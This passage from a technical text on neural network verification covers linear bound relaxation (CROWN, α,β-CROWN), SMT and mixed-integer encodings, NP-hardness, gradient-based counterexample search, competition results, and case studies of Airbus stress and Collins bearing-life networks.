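A verifier can also split on the state of a ReLU rather than on the network's input. It assumes in one branch that the unit's input is at least zero, so the unit outputs it unchanged, and in the other that the unit's input is negative, so the unit outputs zero. In the small network the two kinds of split are the same, because the second hidden unit receives x itself. In an image classifier they differ greatly, because one ReLU can depend on thousands of pixels.

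### Linear relaxation

CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps more of the connection between units by using straight lines as bounds instead of fixed numbers. Let z be the input to a ReLU, with known limits l and u. If l is at least zero, the unit simply returns z, and if u is at most zero, it returns 0. In both cases the ReLU is stable and needs no approximation. (This use of the word concerns a single neuron, not the stability of the network.) If l is negative and u positive, the ReLU is unstable, and CROWN encloses its bent graph between two lines:

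λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with λ between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, from height 0 at z = l to height u at z = u. The lower line passes through the bend at zero, and any slope λ from 0 to 1 keeps it below the graph.

In the small network the first unit is stable and equals x + 1. The second is unstable, with l = −0.5 and u = 0.5, so its upper line is 0.5x + 0.25. The network subtracts this unit, which means that its upper line gives a lower bound on the output:

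f(x) ≥ (x + 1) − (0.5x + 0.25) = 0.5x + 0.75.

The right-hand side is lowest at x = −0.5, where it equals 0.5. For the upper bound the calculation uses the lower line:

f(x) ≤ (x + 1) − λx = 1 + (1 − λ)x.

This is highest at x = 0.5, where the upper bound is 1.5 with λ = 0, 1.25 with λ = 0.5, and 1 with λ = 1. Even the worst choice, λ = 0, gives [0.5, 1.5], which proves the property with tolerance 0.6 without any splitting. The best choice, λ = 1, gives the true range, [0.5, 1]. These bounds are tighter than interval bounds because the terms in x partly cancel before the program inserts any numbers.

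For a deeper network, CROWN works backwards from the output. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden units and replaces each unit with one of its two lines. For a lower bound, it uses the lower line if the unit's coefficient is positive and the upper line if it is negative. It then writes the inputs of those units as weighted sums of the layer before and repeats the step until only the network's inputs remain. This gives a linear function a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + c that never exceeds the true output. If each input may vary by r around a central value, the minimum of this function is its value at the centre minus r(|a₁| + |a₂| + …). The method also needs l and u for every hidden unit, which it can find by running the same procedure on each layer in turn.

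Two later versions make up much of α,β-CROWN, the program that won the verification competition in 2025 and 2026. The α part improves each lower slope λ with gradient steps, much as training improves weights. In the small network, this would move λ to 1.

The β part allows bound propagation to use the assumptions made in a split. Take the branch where x is negative. The second unit is then 0 and f(x) = x + 1, but if the program still evaluates this over the whole interval, it gets an upper bound of 1.5. Since x is at most zero in this branch, −βx is at least zero for any positive β. The program can therefore add it to the upper bound without making the bound false:

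f(x) ≤ x + 1 − βx = 1 + (1 − β)x.

With β = 1 the bound falls to 1, which is exact for this branch. Earlier verifiers solved a separate optimisation problem for each branch. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that this addition turns the work into matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor (GPU) can compute bounds for thousands of branches at once. One of their runs handled nearly 50,000 branches in ten rounds.

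### Exact encodings

Linear bounds are exact for the small network because it has only one unstable ReLU. When a network has many unstable ReLUs, the gaps between the lines usually add up. An exact encoding leaves no gaps because it describes the network completely as a set of constraints. A general solver then checks whether any input satisfies them.

One kind of solver handles satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which means that it accepts formulas combining arithmetic with logical words such as "or". A ReLU with input z and output h becomes a choice between two cases:

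(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z < 0 and h = 0).

The engineer adds the limits on the input and the negation of the property. For the small network with tolerance 0.6, the negation is "y < 0.4 or y > 1.6", where y is the output. The first ReLU is always active, so only the second needs to be split into cases. If x ≥ 0, then y = (x + 1) − x = 1. If x < 0, then y = x + 1, which lies between 0.5 and 1. Both cases contradict both parts of the negation, so the query is UNSAT and the property holds.

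Once the solver fixes the state of every ReLU, only linear constraints remain. Linear programming, a standard method for such constraints, can decide each of these cases efficiently, but there can be an enormous number of them. Reluplex, a solver from 2017, and its successor Marabou therefore avoid listing them all. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes how Marabou fixes one ReLU at a time and computes bounds after each choice. If the bounds rule out a violation, Marabou discards every case that contains those choices.

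Elsaleh and colleagues also made Marabou record the combinations of neuron states it had ruled out, for use in later queries. If no violating input in a region makes neuron 3 active and neuron 8 inactive, then no violating input in a smaller region inside it does either. An engineer looking for the largest stable region around an input runs many related queries, and reusing the record made Marabou up to 1.9 times as fast.

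*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that combines case splits with bounds. The network has two inputs, four hidden ReLUs and two outputs, and the property to prove is that the first output always exceeds the second. The program subtracts the upper limit of the second output from the lower limit of the first, and a positive difference proves the property. The difference starts at −0.166. Linear programming then tightens the limits on the hidden units, which shows that one ReLU is always active and raises the difference to −0.094. The program next splits on another ReLU. In the inactive branch the difference rises to 0.0001, which proves the property there. In the active branch it hardly changes, so the program must split again.

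The other common encoding is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable ReLU receives a binary variable a, equal to 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is inactive, and four constraints:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ua, and h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

The second and fourth constraints force h = z when a = 1, and the first and third force h = 0 when a = 0. The negated property can be added as another constraint on the output, or the solver can maximise the violation and check whether the maximum is above zero.

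Mixed-integer solvers usually begin by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem linear and easy to solve. For the second unit of the small network, the last two constraints become h ≤ 0.5a and h ≤ x + 0.5 − 0.5a. Adding them gives 2h ≤ x + 0.5, or h ≤ 0.5x + 0.25, which is CROWN's upper line. The solver then restores exactness by branching on a, just as a verifier splits on a ReLU. The limits l and u also affect its speed, since tight limits leave fewer binary variables and a smaller gap between the relaxed and exact problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN uses this encoding for smaller networks, with limits from its own linear bounds.

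### Why exact verification is NP-hard

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. This follows from the NP-hardness of 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". A small network can represent any such list, so a fast method for verifying networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

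Each input stands for one variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The condition "A or B or not C" fails only when A = 0, B = 0 and C = 1. The unit ReLU(C − A − B) equals 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven. Adding one such unit for each condition gives an output that is zero exactly when all the conditions hold.

A network's inputs can also take values such as 0.5, which the construction has to exclude. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive everywhere between. A second output sums this expression over all the variables. The original conditions have a solution if and only if some input with values between 0 and 1 makes both outputs zero. A verifier that always answered this query quickly would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and no known method does so in every case.

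NP-hardness describes the worst case, and many practical queries are much easier. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. Ladner and colleagues report that four verifiers settled all of these networks, with a time limit of about 100 seconds for each. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, have 300 ReLUs and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 10⁹⁰. The original checks of their properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 properties within 116 seconds each.

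### What determines the running time

The difficulty of a proof usually depends more on the number of unstable ReLUs than on the total number. A network with n unstable ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive states, and stable ReLUs don't add to this number. Relusplitter, a program by Li and Nguyen that supplied one of the competition's test sets, rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable while the network's function stays the same, which makes the same property harder to prove.

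The small network allows a similar change. Over the interval, its first unit equals x + 1, or equivalently 1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). The new network gives the same outputs but has three unstable ReLUs instead of one, so the number of possible combinations rises from two to eight. The best upper bound from the linear method also rises, from 1 to 1.25.

The number of inputs matters most when a verifier splits the input region. Halving each of five inputs once gives 32 boxes, while doing the same for the 216 loads in the Airbus network from the first section gives about 10⁶⁵. Input splitting therefore suits control networks with a few physical inputs, and verifiers of image classifiers usually split on ReLUs instead.

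A larger region makes more ReLUs unstable and widens the gap between their lines. If a unit's input ranges from −r to r, the upper line passes r/2 above the bend, so doubling r doubles the gap. In the small network, a region from 0.1 to 0.5 would leave no ReLU unstable.

Training can offset some of this effect. Kaulen trained six image classifiers for the competition with a method that makes later proofs easier, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For two networks that classified small colour photographs, pixel values could change by 2/255 of the full range, and α,β-CROWN timed out on 6.6% of images for the narrower network and 14.3% for the wider one. It timed out on only 1.3% for two other networks, even though the permitted change was larger, at 8/255. However, those networks had been trained for the larger change and classified only 57%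 to 58% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 84% to 85% for the first two.

Properties that only just hold are usually the slowest to prove. The computed bound equals the true worst case plus some error, and the verifier must keep splitting the region until the error is smaller than the remaining margin. Suppose the output of the small network must not exceed 1 + m. The true maximum is 1, so m is the margin. For a piece of width w in the right half, intervals give an upper bound of 1 + w, so no piece can be wider than m. With repeated halving, a margin of 0.1 takes 8 pieces, a margin of 0.01 takes 64 and a margin of 0.001 takes 512. The growth can be much steeper with several inputs, because each may need finer division.

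If m is zero, the property is still true, but interval bounds with input splitting never prove it. A case split on the second ReLU proves it, since f(x) = (x + 1) − x = 1 whenever x is at least zero. Whether a verifier is complete therefore depends on how it splits and how it computes bounds within each part.

Properties that only just fail can be slow to check for a similar reason. If violations fill a large part of the region, one of the first inputs the verifier tries will probably be a counterexample, but if they fill only a tiny part, the verifier may have to divide the region many times before its bounds lead it to one.

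### The networks that current verifiers handle

The annual competition gives the best overview of current scale, because its organisers run all the programs on cloud computers of equal cost, with time limits from seconds to many minutes per property. The table shows some of the networks from 2026 and the share of properties that α,β-CROWN settled, by proof or counterexample.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Share settled |
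|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts, convolutional | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 61.5% |
| Residual networks for photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 80% |
| Residual network for photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 88.5% |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 100% |
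| Image generators joined to a second network that checks the image | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 95% |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 100% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. VGG16 is the largest network in the table, but some of its 18 properties allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers are nearly 2,000 times smaller than VGG16 but were much harder for α,β-CROWN to verify.

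The choice of properties also affects these shares. For the transformers and the residual networks, the designers removed properties that plain CROWN could prove, so a verifier would do better on randomly chosen images. A different program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer properties. But the designers had also removed most transformer properties with counterexamples, so this test would probably not detect a verifier that reported proofs of false properties.

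Kaulen and colleagues list the same sizes for these networks in 2025. Verifiers can handle larger networks than the competition's, but recent progress has been more in speed than in network size. For example, the α,β-CROWN team reported in 2025 that a new way to discard parts of the region could cut running time by more than half when proving that certain controllers are stable over time.

Verification can run out of memory before it runs out of time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured a digit classifier whose weights take up about 1.5 megabytes. During branch and bound, the adjustable slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes because the program stores slopes for thousands of branches at once. For one of the residual networks, the weights needed 95 megabytes and the slopes more than 4 gigabytes. Spreading the weights over two GPUs therefore saved almost no memory during branch and bound.

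### The distance to large language models

Large language models are transformers, the architecture on which verifiers did worst in the table above. The vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of their test images correctly. Their designers kept them small and replaced one of the usual operations with a simpler one. Llama-3.1-8B, the language model from the previous section, has about 8 billion parameters, roughly 100,000 times as many as these vision transformers.

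Transformers are hard to verify partly because of their size and partly because of the operations they use. Their attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input, then apply the softmax function, which turns scores into positive weights that sum to one. Many language models also replace ReLU, which consists of two straight pieces, with smooth curves such as GELU. Splitting a smooth curve reduces the approximation error but doesn't remove it, because the pieces are still curved.

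*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports an attempt to certify GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, and BERT-tiny, a sentence classifier with 4.4 million. The method bounds the effect of very small changes to the numbers that represent the text inside the model, and includes a safety multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, sampling and directed search exposed some false certificates. With a multiplier of 2, they exposed none in 450 cases, but the share of cases certified at one size of change fell from 54% to 40%. The certificates are not formal proofs, because the evidence for the multiplier comes from tests.

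A useful input region is also harder to define for text. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of texts grows exponentially with their length. A verifier that can only run the model and see its outputs may have to try nearly all of them. The alternative is to restrict the texts to a set with a simple formal description, such as all sentences that follow a fixed pattern, and reason about that description.

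The competition's language test set, safeNLP, avoids most of these problems by verifying only a small classifier. One of its two tasks is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden ReLUs classifies them. The designers generated many rewordings of a sentence and took the smallest box containing all their numbers. A verifier then tries to prove that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. In 2026 α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these properties within 20 seconds each. The proofs do not cover the language model that produces the numbers, and a new rewording may fall outside the box.

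## Searching for violations first and proving the rest

A verifier can spend a long time on a property that turns out to be false. A gradient-based search often refutes such a property in a fraction of a second by finding one input that violates it, so engineers commonly search first and run the verifier only on properties that the search didn't refute. Unlike sampling, this kind of search doesn't estimate how common violations are.

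### Following the gradient

The gradient of an output is a list of slopes, one for each input, that show how fast the output changes as that input changes. Training programs compute gradients with respect to the weights to adjust them, while a search keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the inputs. One calculation gives all the slopes and takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs of the network.

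The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and two colleagues published in 2014, uses only the sign of each slope. To raise the output, it moves every input with a positive slope to its upper limit and every input with a negative slope to its lower limit. If each input may change by up to ε, the new input is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇f(x)),

where ∇f(x) is the gradient at x. To lower the output, the method subtracts the same step. In the small network from the earlier sections, f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), the slope at x = 0 is 1, under the usual convention that ReLU has slope zero at zero. A step to the left therefore lowers the output. It ends at x = −0.5, where the output is 0.5, and this refutes the property with tolerance 0.4.

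The slopes at one point may be misleading further away. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues popularised in 2017, therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the slopes after each one:

1. Start at the given input, or at a random point in the region.
2. Compute the gradient of the quantity to increase.
3. Move every input by a small fixed step in the direction of its slope's sign.
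4. Return any input that has left the region to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection in the method's name.
5. Run the network. If the output violates the property, report the input as a counterexample. Otherwise go back to step 2, up to a set number of times.

Both methods can fail on very simple functions. The small network is flat to the right of zero, so a search that starts at x = 0.2 finds a slope of zero and stays where it is. A search can also climb the wrong hill. Take another function on the same interval,

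h(x) = 0.6x + 3 ReLU(−x − 0.2),

with a given input of 0 and a tolerance of 0.4. The slope at 0 is positive, so an upward search moves right and ends at x = 0.5, where the output has risen by only 0.3. A downward search with small steps settles near x = −0.2, where the output has fallen by 0.12. Neither reaches the left end of the interval, where the output is 0.6 and violates the property.

Random starting points reduce this risk. An upward search for h that starts left of −0.2 moves left and finds the violation. That region makes up 30% of the interval, so ten random starts all miss the violation with probability 0.7^10, or about 3%. Ten random samples without a search all miss it 42% of the time, because only 8.3% of the interval violates the property.

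### Pushing a number past its tolerance

Goodfellow, Madry and their colleagues designed these methods for classifiers, where the search looks for an input that the network misclassifies. A numerical output has no wrong class, so the search needs a different objective. If l_i and u_i are the lower and upper limits for output i, the program can maximise f_i(x′) − u_i to push the output above its band, or l_i − f_i(x′) to push it below. A positive value of either expression means the output has left the band. The limits are constants, so the program only needs the gradient of f_i or its negative.

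The function g from the first section is the largest of these quantities over all outputs. A program could maximise g directly, but the gradient of g depends only on the output that is currently nearest its limit or furthest beyond it. Suppose output A is 0.1 short of its limit and can get no closer than 0.05, while output B is 0.5 short but could overshoot by 0.3. A search on g would move A towards its limit and might never try B. Ducoffe and colleagues avoid this at Airbus by attacking each output separately, once upwards and once downwards, which takes up to 162 searches per test point for 81 outputs.

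Another approach, which Ducoffe describes, is to turn the numerical property into a classification problem. For an output y with limits l and u, the program computes three scores:

- "inside the band": the smaller of y − l and u − y
- "too low": l − y
- "too high": y − u

With limits of 190 and 210, a prediction of 207 gives scores of 3, −17 and −3, so "inside" has the highest score. A prediction of 212 gives −2, −22 and 2, so "too high" does. The stability property then holds if the class is "inside" over the whole region, so engineers can use any attack written for classifiers. Ducoffe lists several, including DeepFool, which repeatedly approximates the class boundaries by flat surfaces and moves to the nearest one, and AutoAttack, which runs a fixed set of three attacks.

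### Why random sampling does badly with many inputs

Before Airbus adopted formal methods, its engineers checked stability by testing random inputs near each test point. Ducoffe and colleagues say this is incomplete and takes a lot of computation, because the samples have to cover so many inputs. A simple linear function shows how large the disadvantage of random sampling is.

Let f be the sum of 216 inputs, each of which may change by up to ε. The output changes most, by 216ε, when all the inputs move in the same direction. The slope of f with respect to each input is 1, so FGSM finds this worst case in one step.

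A random draw raises some inputs and lowers others, so most of the changes cancel. A uniform change between −ε and ε has a standard deviation of ε/√3, so the sum of 216 independent changes has a standard deviation of ε√(216/3), or about 8.5ε. A typical random draw therefore produces about 4% of the worst change, which is 216ε.

Hoeffding's inequality, which the section on sampling used for averages, also limits the chance of a large sum. For n independent changes with mean zero, each between −ε and ε, the probability that their sum reaches s is at most

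e^(−s²/(2nε²)).

Half of the worst change is s = 108ε. With n = 216, the exponent is −11,664/432 = −27, and e^−27 is about 2 in a trillion. An engineer would need more than 500 billion draws on average to see a change that large, which would take about six days at a million runs per second. It could take longer, because the inequality gives only an upper limit on the probability.

The gap widens with the number of inputs. For a sum of n inputs, the worst change is √(3n) times the standard deviation of a random change. This ratio is about 4 for the six inputs of the collision-detection network in the section on sampling, 25 for 216 inputs and 670 for the 150,528 inputs of the image classifier VGG16. Real networks are not linear, but a ReLU network is linear within each combination of neuron states, so its slopes are often a good guide over a small region.

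For the linear function with a tolerance just below 108ε, gradient search immediately finds a violation, while a uniformly random sample has a probability of only about 2 in a trillion or less of violating the property. That probability applies only if the input errors are independent, but one badly calibrated instrument could shift many of the 216 inputs together.

### The Airbus stress networks

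Ducoffe and colleagues tested the whole sequence of search and proof on neural networks that predict stress in aircraft structures. Airlines inspect and replace structural parts on a schedule that often assumes every aircraft in a fleet has a similar flight history and therefore similar fatigue. Individual schedules could reduce maintenance, but they require knowing the stresses each aircraft has actually sustained, which physical simulations are too slow to calculate routinely. A neural network can approximate the simulations with a small fraction of the computation.

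Each network maps the 216 loads to the 81 stresses through two hidden layers of 165 ReLU units each, with 330 ReLUs and about 77,000 parameters in total. Ducoffe and colleagues trained five versions for between 2 and 10,000 passes through the training data (epochs). They describe the networks as research prototypes, less mature than the ones Airbus was developing for use.

For loads that vary by up to 5%, the limit on output i, which the first section gave in words, is

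|f_i(x′) − f_i(x)| ≤ c, if |f_i(x)| ≤ T,

|f_i(x′) − f_i(x)| ≤ p · |f_i(x)|, if |f_i(x)| > T,

with T = 10, c = 1 and p = 0.05. Ducoffe and colleagues call this property the "bow tie". On a graph of the permitted change against the original prediction, the small predictions form a knot of constant width and the larger ones form two wings that widen away from it.

The constants make the limit tightest just outside the knot. A prediction of 10 may change by 1, but a prediction of 10.1 may change by only about 0.5, and the permitted change returns to 1 only when the prediction reaches 20. Ducoffe and colleagues found that almost all violations involved predictions above 10, and that the networks almost never broke the limit inside the knot.

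Even a perfectly accurate network may be unable to meet the limit on stress changes in the wings. Suppose a stress is the sum of two contributions, +100 and −60, each proportional to one load. The stress is 40, so the 5% limit allows it to change by 2. If the first load rises by 5% and the second falls by 5%, the contributions become +105 and −57, and the stress rises by 8 to 48. If all the contributions had the same sign, the stress would change by at most 5%, which the limit just allows. A violation may therefore mean that the tolerance is unsuitable rather than that the network is faulty. Ducoffe and colleagues see a need to examine whether looser limits are feasible.

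They checked 1,000 test points, whose distribution matched the training data and represented the operating domain. Every point went through up to three stages:

1. PGD searched for a counterexample, with 20 steps of size 0.01 for each output and direction. A single output outside its band was enough to refute the point.
2. CROWN, the linear bound method from the previous section, tried to prove the points that the search had not refuted.
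3. An exact solver, using a mixed-integer program, decided the points that were still open. It had two yes-or-no variables for each output, one for "too high" and one for "too low", and a constraint that at least one of the 162 must be "yes". One query therefore covered all the outputs.

(In its review of earlier work, the paper swaps the labels "complete" and "incomplete", but its description of these stages uses them correctly.)

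The solver had a limit of 300 seconds per point and never reached it. All the calculations ran on a computer with an Apple M2 Pro processor. Ducoffe and colleagues report detailed results for two of the networks:

| | Trained for 2 epochs | Trained for 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Points that search refuted | 442 | 448 |
| Points that CROWN proved | 554 | 529 |
| Points that the exact solver proved | 4 | 23 |
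| Points still undecided | 0 | 0 |
| Time for search | 10.7 s | 11.5 s |
| Time for CROWN | 2.0 s | 1.9 s |
| Time for the exact solver | 3.9 s | 307 s |
| Total time | 16.6 s | 320 s |

More training did not make the predictions more stable. The share of unstable points was 44.2% after 2 epochs and 44.8% after 500, although ordinary training usually improves accuracy over this period. The extra training did make the proofs harder. CROWN left 4 stable points unproved in the network trained for 2 epochs and 23 in the one trained for 500, and the solver's average time on these points rose from about 1 second to 13.

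In the network trained for 50 epochs, attacks succeeded far more often on some of the 81 output stresses than on others. Since one bad output is enough to fail a test point, a few vulnerable stresses can account for many of the failures. The search tried the outputs in numerical order, and Ducoffe and colleagues point out that starting with the vulnerable ones would save time.

### Where the time goes

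Ducoffe and colleagues also ran the exact solver without the other stages, and with only one of them:

| Methods, in order | 2 epochs | 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solver alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |
| CROWN, exact solver | 267 s | 827 s |
| Search, exact solver | 19.8 s | 580 s |
| Search, CROWN, exact solver | 16.6 s | 320 s |

All four sequences gave the same verdict on every point, so they differed only in running time. The full sequence was 16 times as fast as the solver alone for the first network and 3.4 times as fast for the second.

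For the network with 2 epochs of training, nearly all the time saved came from the search. Without it, the solver spent about 258 of its 267 seconds on the 442 unstable points, which PGD refuted in less than 11 seconds. Bounds cannot refute such points, so the solver has to look for a counterexample itself. It spent only about 9 seconds on the stable points. CROWN saved little time here because the program already computes its own bounds before it starts the exact calculation. These bounds are similar to CROWN's but often looser, and they proved all but four of the stable points.

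CROWN made a larger difference for the network trained for 500 epochs. Without it, the solver needed about 570 seconds after the search for the 552 stable points. CROWN proved 529 of them in under 2 seconds, which saved the solver about 260 seconds. The other 23 points took 96% of the full sequence's total time.

The order of the search and CROWN affects the time but not the result. A sound verifier never proves a point stable if it has a counterexample, so the points that neither method settles are the same in either order. CROWN took about 3.3 seconds for all 1,000 points, and the search took 11 seconds. If the search takes roughly the same time on every point, running CROWN first would have saved 4 or 5 seconds. This saving is more than a quarter of the total time for the first network but hardly noticeable for the second.

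### How reliable the search is

The search found a counterexample for every unstable point in both networks. Ducoffe and colleagues could know this only because the other methods decided all the remaining points. On the second network, the search showed that at least 44.8% of the points were unstable. It found no counterexample for the other 552, but any number of them could still have been unstable. CROWN's proofs narrowed the range to between 44.8% and 47.1%. The exact solver then proved the last 23 points stable, so the share was 44.8% and the search had missed no unstable points.

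This perfect record may not carry over to other networks. The Airbus networks were not trained for stability, and many of their violations were probably large and easy to reach from the test point. Ducoffe and colleagues say that more stable networks may need more advanced attacks. Stability training can also selectively remove the violations that a search finds. One method that Ducoffe describes runs an attack on the network during training and adds the resulting inputs to the training data, with target outputs moved back inside the permitted band. If the training succeeds, the remaining violations are mostly ones that the attack tends to miss, so testing the network with the same attack will give too favourable a result.

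A competition for verifiers provides evidence of such misses. Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, describe two sets of 72 properties each for image classifiers that had been trained against attacks. For each image, the designers used an attack to search for the smallest change that altered the class, then set the property's limit to at most 70% of the change they found, so their search suggested that the class was stable within the limit. Three verifiers nevertheless found counterexamples to 12 properties in one set and 11 in the other, 16% overall.

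In another set, the designers kept only images on which PGD had found no counterexample with 100 steps and 20 random starts. They had trained these networks partly with attacks and partly with a method that uses guaranteed bounds. Two verifiers still found counterexamples to 3 of the 98 properties, and one of the verifiers took less than two seconds for each. Some of these counterexamples may depend on the small numerical margin that earlier competitions allowed. The verifiers may also have used better searches of their own, since at least one, VeriNet, includes a gradient-based search. Either way, a search may find nothing because its settings were wrong.

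The same problem affects measurements of progress. Ducoffe reports that training with guaranteed bounds lowered the "fooling rate", the share of test points on which an attack succeeds, by 5% to 10% for five difficult stress outputs compared with earlier networks. The rate can fall because the network has become more stable or because violations have become harder to find, and only proofs on the remaining points can tell which.

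Proofs will also take up more of the total time as networks become more stable, because the search will refute fewer points. In the network trained for 500 epochs, CROWN failed on about 4% of the stable points. If all 1,000 points had been stable and equally hard to prove, the exact solver would have needed more than 9 minutes to check the 42 or so that CROWN couldn't prove.

### The Collins bearing-life estimator

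*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (2023) describes how Kirov, Rollini and colleagues checked a network at Collins Aerospace by attempting a proof before searching for violations. The network estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical bearing in an aircraft, the time until the bearing will need replacement, from measurements of its condition at a series of recent times. It is a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at many positions along its input.

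The estimator was also the test case for ForMuLA, a project in which Collins and EASA examined how formal methods could support the approval of machine learning. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* notes that maintenance staff use the estimates on the ground. Cofer lists statistical checks of the data, proofs of stability, robustness and monotonicity, and an assessment of how well the tools scale to larger problems. EASA concluded that formal methods can help meet several of its certification objectives, but that the tools need further development before they can handle networks with many inputs.

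Stability has the same meaning here as in the Airbus study. Monotonicity concerns the direction of changes in the estimate. For example, the estimated life should not rise when a measurement that indicates damage rises. Neither property implies the other. An estimator that adds one hour of life for each increase in vibration may be stable, but it is not monotonic. Monotonicity allows an estimate to drop from 1,000 hours to 10 after a tiny increase in vibration, which would violate stability.

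In its simplest form, a monotonicity property fixes a test point x and requires f(x′) ≤ f(x) for every x′ reached by raising certain measurements. The two sides are equal when x′ = x, so the property has no margin there. As the previous section explained, this makes it hard to prove with loose bounds. However, a single gradient calculation can be enough to refute it. If the slope for one of the rising measurements is positive at x, a small enough increase in that measurement raises the estimate and violates the property.

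Engineers would ideally prove both properties for all possible inputs. A global stability property requires

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ t for every pair of inputs x and x′ that are close together.

Both inputs vary, so a verifier has to reason about two copies of the network at once. It also has to cover the whole input domain, where many more ReLUs can switch between active and inactive. According to Ladner and colleagues, the standard language for verification queries had no way to apply one network several times in the same property until version 2.0 appeared in 2026.

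Kirov and colleagues therefore replaced each global property with a set of local ones, centred on the points of the test dataset. Once x is fixed, f(x) is a fixed number, and the verifier has to consider only one copy of the network over a small region. Inputs outside these regions remain unchecked. Kirov and colleagues regard the test points as representative, but they leave it to future work to support this reduction empirically and to bound its error mathematically.

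They first checked the local properties with abstract interpretation, which, like interval bounds, computes with sets guaranteed to contain every possible value. They then used simulation-based falsification on the properties that this step did not prove.

This order makes sense if the bounds take little computation and most properties hold, because few properties are then left for the search. Unlike the Airbus sequence, though, it does not end with an exact solver, so some properties can remain undecided. The small network's property with tolerance 0.6 would remain undecided if the first step used only interval bounds on the whole region.

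### The bearing-life benchmark

Collins also made the estimator available to other researchers. Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, present it as a test problem for verifiers, with trained networks, test data, example properties and a program that generates more of them. The competition adopted the problem in 2022 and still used it in 2026. It contains three convolutional networks of different sizes and three kinds of property:

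- Robustness properties, which are stability properties in the terms of the Airbus study, let between 2 and 16 inputs vary by 5% to 40% around a test point.
- Monotonicity properties shift inputs in one direction by 5% to 20%.
- "If-then" properties require the estimated life to lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in certain ranges.

The 2022 competition used 62 of these properties. Müller and colleagues list 16 as proved, 46 (74%) as violated and none as undecided. These figures cover all three kinds of property, and some of the permitted changes are much larger than ordinary sensor noise. The figures come from the competition, not from Collins's own two-step check.

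| Tool | Properties proved | Properties refuted | Answers penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 16 | 45 | 0 |
| MN-BaB | 16 | 44 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 15 | 45 | 1 |
| VeriNet | 16 | 43 | 0 |
| PeregriNN | 14 | 42 | 0 |
| CGDTest | 1 | 42 | 15 |

Most violations were easy to find. Not counting start-up time, α,β-CROWN refuted 41 of the 46 violated properties in at most 0.1 seconds each. A few took some tools much longer than others. For one property, MN-BaB took 203 seconds to find a counterexample, while CGDTest, which relies on search alone, took 0.2 seconds.

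CGDTest starts from a random input and uses gradient descent to reduce a measure of how far the input is from being a counterexample. When this measure reaches zero, the input is a counterexample. CGDTest refuted 42 properties this way, almost as many as the best verifiers. But it also reported that properties held, which this kind of search cannot establish. Over the whole competition, 41 of its answers were wrong, and Müller and colleagues note that it often reported that a property held when other tools had found counterexamples.

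The one bearing-life property that CGDTest received credit for proving was false. Four of the other tools reached no answer on it. α,β-CROWN correctly reported a violation but failed to save the counterexample, so the organisers had no evidence and deducted 100 points. Its developers supplied the counterexample after the scoring, and the organisers then recorded the property as violated.

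## Stability over time: simulated runs and Lyapunov proofs

The earlier sections cover properties of a single run of a network. A network that steers a vehicle runs many times a second, and each output affects the next input. Control engineers call this a closed loop. They want to know whether the system's state, such as the vehicle's position and speed, returns to a target from every starting state in some region. The set of all starting states from which it returns is the region of attraction.

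Suppose x is a vehicle's distance in metres from the centre of its lane, with negative values to the left. At each step, the steering network and the vehicle's motion together change x to

g(x) = 0.5x + 0.5x³.

A vehicle that starts at a distance of 0.8 moves towards the centre, with its next distances about 0.66, 0.47 and 0.29. A vehicle that starts at exactly 1 stays there, and one that starts anywhere beyond 1 moves away. The region of attraction is therefore the interval between −1 and 1.

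A simulated run covers one starting position and a limited time. When the vehicle starts 1.0001 metres from the centre, it is only 1.003 metres away after five steps, so a five-step simulation would show nothing unusual. After 13 steps, it is 2.7 metres away.

### Why a Lyapunov function proves stability

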